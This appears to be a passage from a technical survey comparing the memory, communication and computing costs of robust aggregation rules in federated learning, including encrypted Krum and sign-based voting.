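SpectralKrum's history doesn't grow with the number of clients, because the server stores only the combined updates. However, the main directions need up to another 1.8 GB of memory while the server uses them.

signSGD-FD loses most of the memory advantage of one-bit votes because the server has to store estimates. At 32 bits each, these estimates take as much memory as one full update from every client. This was a small amount in Park and Lee's experiments, where 15 clients and 850,000 parameters required only 51 MB.

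FedDAB's measured memory use was 1.17 GB for 20 clients and 5.90 GB for 100, or about 59 MB per client and nearly 20 MB for each of a client's three sign vectors. A sign can be negative, zero or positive, so it needs only two bits, and 20 MB could hold almost 80 million signs. A ResNet9 has far fewer parameters than that, so the server probably stored each sign in a much larger number format than necessary.

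In a CIFAR-100 test, using this history reduced the average success rate of backdoor attacks only slightly, from 1.13% to 0.83%. Zhang and colleagues did not test sign flipping.

The server also has to store a history for every client that may return, even if only a few take part in each round. At 59 MB per client, histories for 10,000 registered phones would take up 590 GB. The server must also recognise each phone when it comes back.

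Published comparisons often leave out memory. Tripathi and colleagues report only times, while Zhang and colleagues give memory figures for FedDAB's sign history but not for the competing rules. Because Multi-Krum and FedDAB have similar aggregation times, a reader could conclude that they need about the same resources, although Multi-Krum stores nothing between rounds.

### Communication

If clients send ordinary, unencrypted updates, most robust rules need no more communication than FedAvg, because each client uploads one update and the server does the remaining computation.

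Sign voting reduces the upload by a factor of 32 because clients send only the sign of each gradient value. On MNIST with 15 clients, Park and Lee found that majority voting and signSGD-FD needed about 30 times less communication than Multi-Krum. When clients sent only their largest gradient values, Multi-Krum needed a third as much communication, but still ten times as much as the sign-based methods. The attackers in this comparison sent random noise instead of flipped signs.

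The geometric median can require more communication if the server can't access individual updates, as in the version by Pillutla and colleagues. Each pass then requires another exchange with the clients, so three passes triple the upload, from 44.7 MB to 134 MB per client in the example.

### Encrypted and secret-shared updates

Individual updates can reveal private data, so some systems hide them from the server. A robust rule must then compare updates that the server cannot read. *PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) used homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

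For Krum, the system works as follows:

1. The servers jointly generate a random number r and publish it only in encrypted form, so no single client or server knows its value. Each client splits its update into equal parts, one per server, and multiplies each part by the encrypted r. The result is an encrypted version of r times that part.
2. For every pair of clients, the servers calculate the encrypted squared differences between their updates.
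3. The servers jointly decrypt the results, which are r² times the true values.
4. Multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't change their order, so the servers can choose Krum's update as usual.

Decryption requires all servers to cooperate, so one honest server can block unauthorised decryption. The next table gives the total communication in GB for 100,000 parameters and two servers.

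| Clients | Length check | FLTrust | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.061 | 0.110 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.132 | 0.824 | 3.220 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.263 | 2.257 | 13.030 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.527 | 5.924 | 26.180 |

Without encryption, 200 clients would upload 80 MB in total for a model of this size. Encrypted Krum needs over 300 times as much, and FLTrust about seven times.

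The 26 GB reported for Krum with 200 clients may even be too low. Between 50 and 100 clients, Krum's communication quadruples along with the number of client pairs, at about 2.6 MB per pair. At that rate, 200 clients would need 52 GB, twice the published figure. Kasyap and colleagues don't explain why the amount per pair changes.

Communication for the trimmed mean grows more slowly because its fixed sorting procedure avoids comparing every pair. The procedure takes on the order of n log² n comparisons per coordinate, so communication should grow by a factor of 2.65 between 100 and 200 clients. The measured factor is 2.62.

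Encryption also takes much more computing time. With 100 clients, Krum needed more than 100 seconds on the server, although computing the same distances between unencrypted updates takes only 1.5 billion operations. The encrypted part of the trimmed mean took 14 seconds with 50 clients and 161 seconds with 100. This increase is larger than n log² n or n² growth would produce, so the published times can't reliably be used to estimate the time needed with more clients. Each client needed only 0.18 seconds of computing with two servers, whichever rule the servers used.

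The servers also check each other's calculations, which adds work. Kasyap and colleagues conclude that the amount of checking doesn't depend on the number of clients, because they count the checks per coordinate. But their procedure for Krum checks every coordinate for every pair of clients. With 100 clients, 100,000 parameters and two servers, each server would make about 250 million checks, each including a slow cryptographic operation. Their breakdown of running times doesn't list these checks separately.

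In another approach, used by Prio and ELSA, clients split their updates into *secret shares*, which reveal nothing unless the servers combine them. Kasyap and colleagues compared both systems with their own, using 200 clients, 500,000 parameters and a simple defence that limits the size of every coordinate.

| System | Sent by each client | Computing time per server |
|---|---|---|
| Prio | 262 MB | 457.9 s |
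| ELSA | 258 MB | 31.4 s |
| PRoVeFL, two servers | 20 MB | 3.5 s |

An ordinary update of this size takes 2 MB. Limiting each coordinate offers little protection against a sign-flipped update of normal size, so these figures don't show what resources Krum or a median would need with secret shares.

### Aggregation time and local training time

Without encryption, clients usually spend much longer training than the server spends combining their updates. For each training example, a network needs at least about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to compute the gradient. One pass over N examples therefore takes at least 6Nd operations, compared with about 1.5n²d for Krum's distances. Krum takes fewer operations than one client's training whenever n is below 2√N, which is about 140 clients if each has 5,000 images. The actual limit is much higher for image networks,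 because they use most parameters many times per image.

Slow devices make the difference larger. In *Large-Scale Federated Learning for IoT Devices*, Atmoko, Setiawan and colleagues simulated networks of up to 5,000 devices that trained a model with 1.2 million parameters. Local training took 3.7 seconds on edge gateways, 13.0 on smartphones and 45.4 on sensors. The server had to wait for the slowest participant, which was often a sensor.

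Uploads can take just as long. The simulated connections ranged from 1 to 100 megabits per second. Uploading a full update for this model takes 38 seconds on the slowest connection, while uploading only the one-bit sign of each value takes 1.2 seconds. In such a network, sending signs can save far more time than choosing a faster aggregation rule.

With enough clients, however, computing Krum's distances takes nearly as long as training on a sensor. Atmoko and colleagues had 30% of devices take part in each round, which gives 30 updates for a network of 100 devices and 1,500 for a network of 5,000. The distances take 1.6 billion operations for 30 updates and 4 trillion for 1,500. At 100 billion operations per second, the larger calculation takes 40 seconds. Storing the 1,500 updates takes 7.2 GB. Averaging the updates in buckets of two before applying Krum would cut the time for the distances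 to about 10 seconds, but Krum would then tolerate a smaller share of attackers.

Aggregation can also be slow relative to training when the network is small. Tripathi and colleagues describe the time SpectralKrum spends finding its main directions as negligible compared with training, but they don't report training times. Their clients trained a 10,000-parameter network on about 500 images each, for one or two passes. On the fast graphics processor they used, that training could take less than the 1.3 seconds SpectralKrum needed per round.

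Some defences also give the clients more work. In FedDAB, each client runs every training example through three models instead of one: the current local model, its previous version and the global model. This makes honest updates more similar, but Zhang and colleagues found that it slightly slowed local training. If it increased the simulated sensors' training time by 10%, it would add about 4.5 seconds to each round, roughly ten times the duration of FedDAB's aggregation step on the server. FLTrust does its extra training on the server, which can run it while waiting for the clients.
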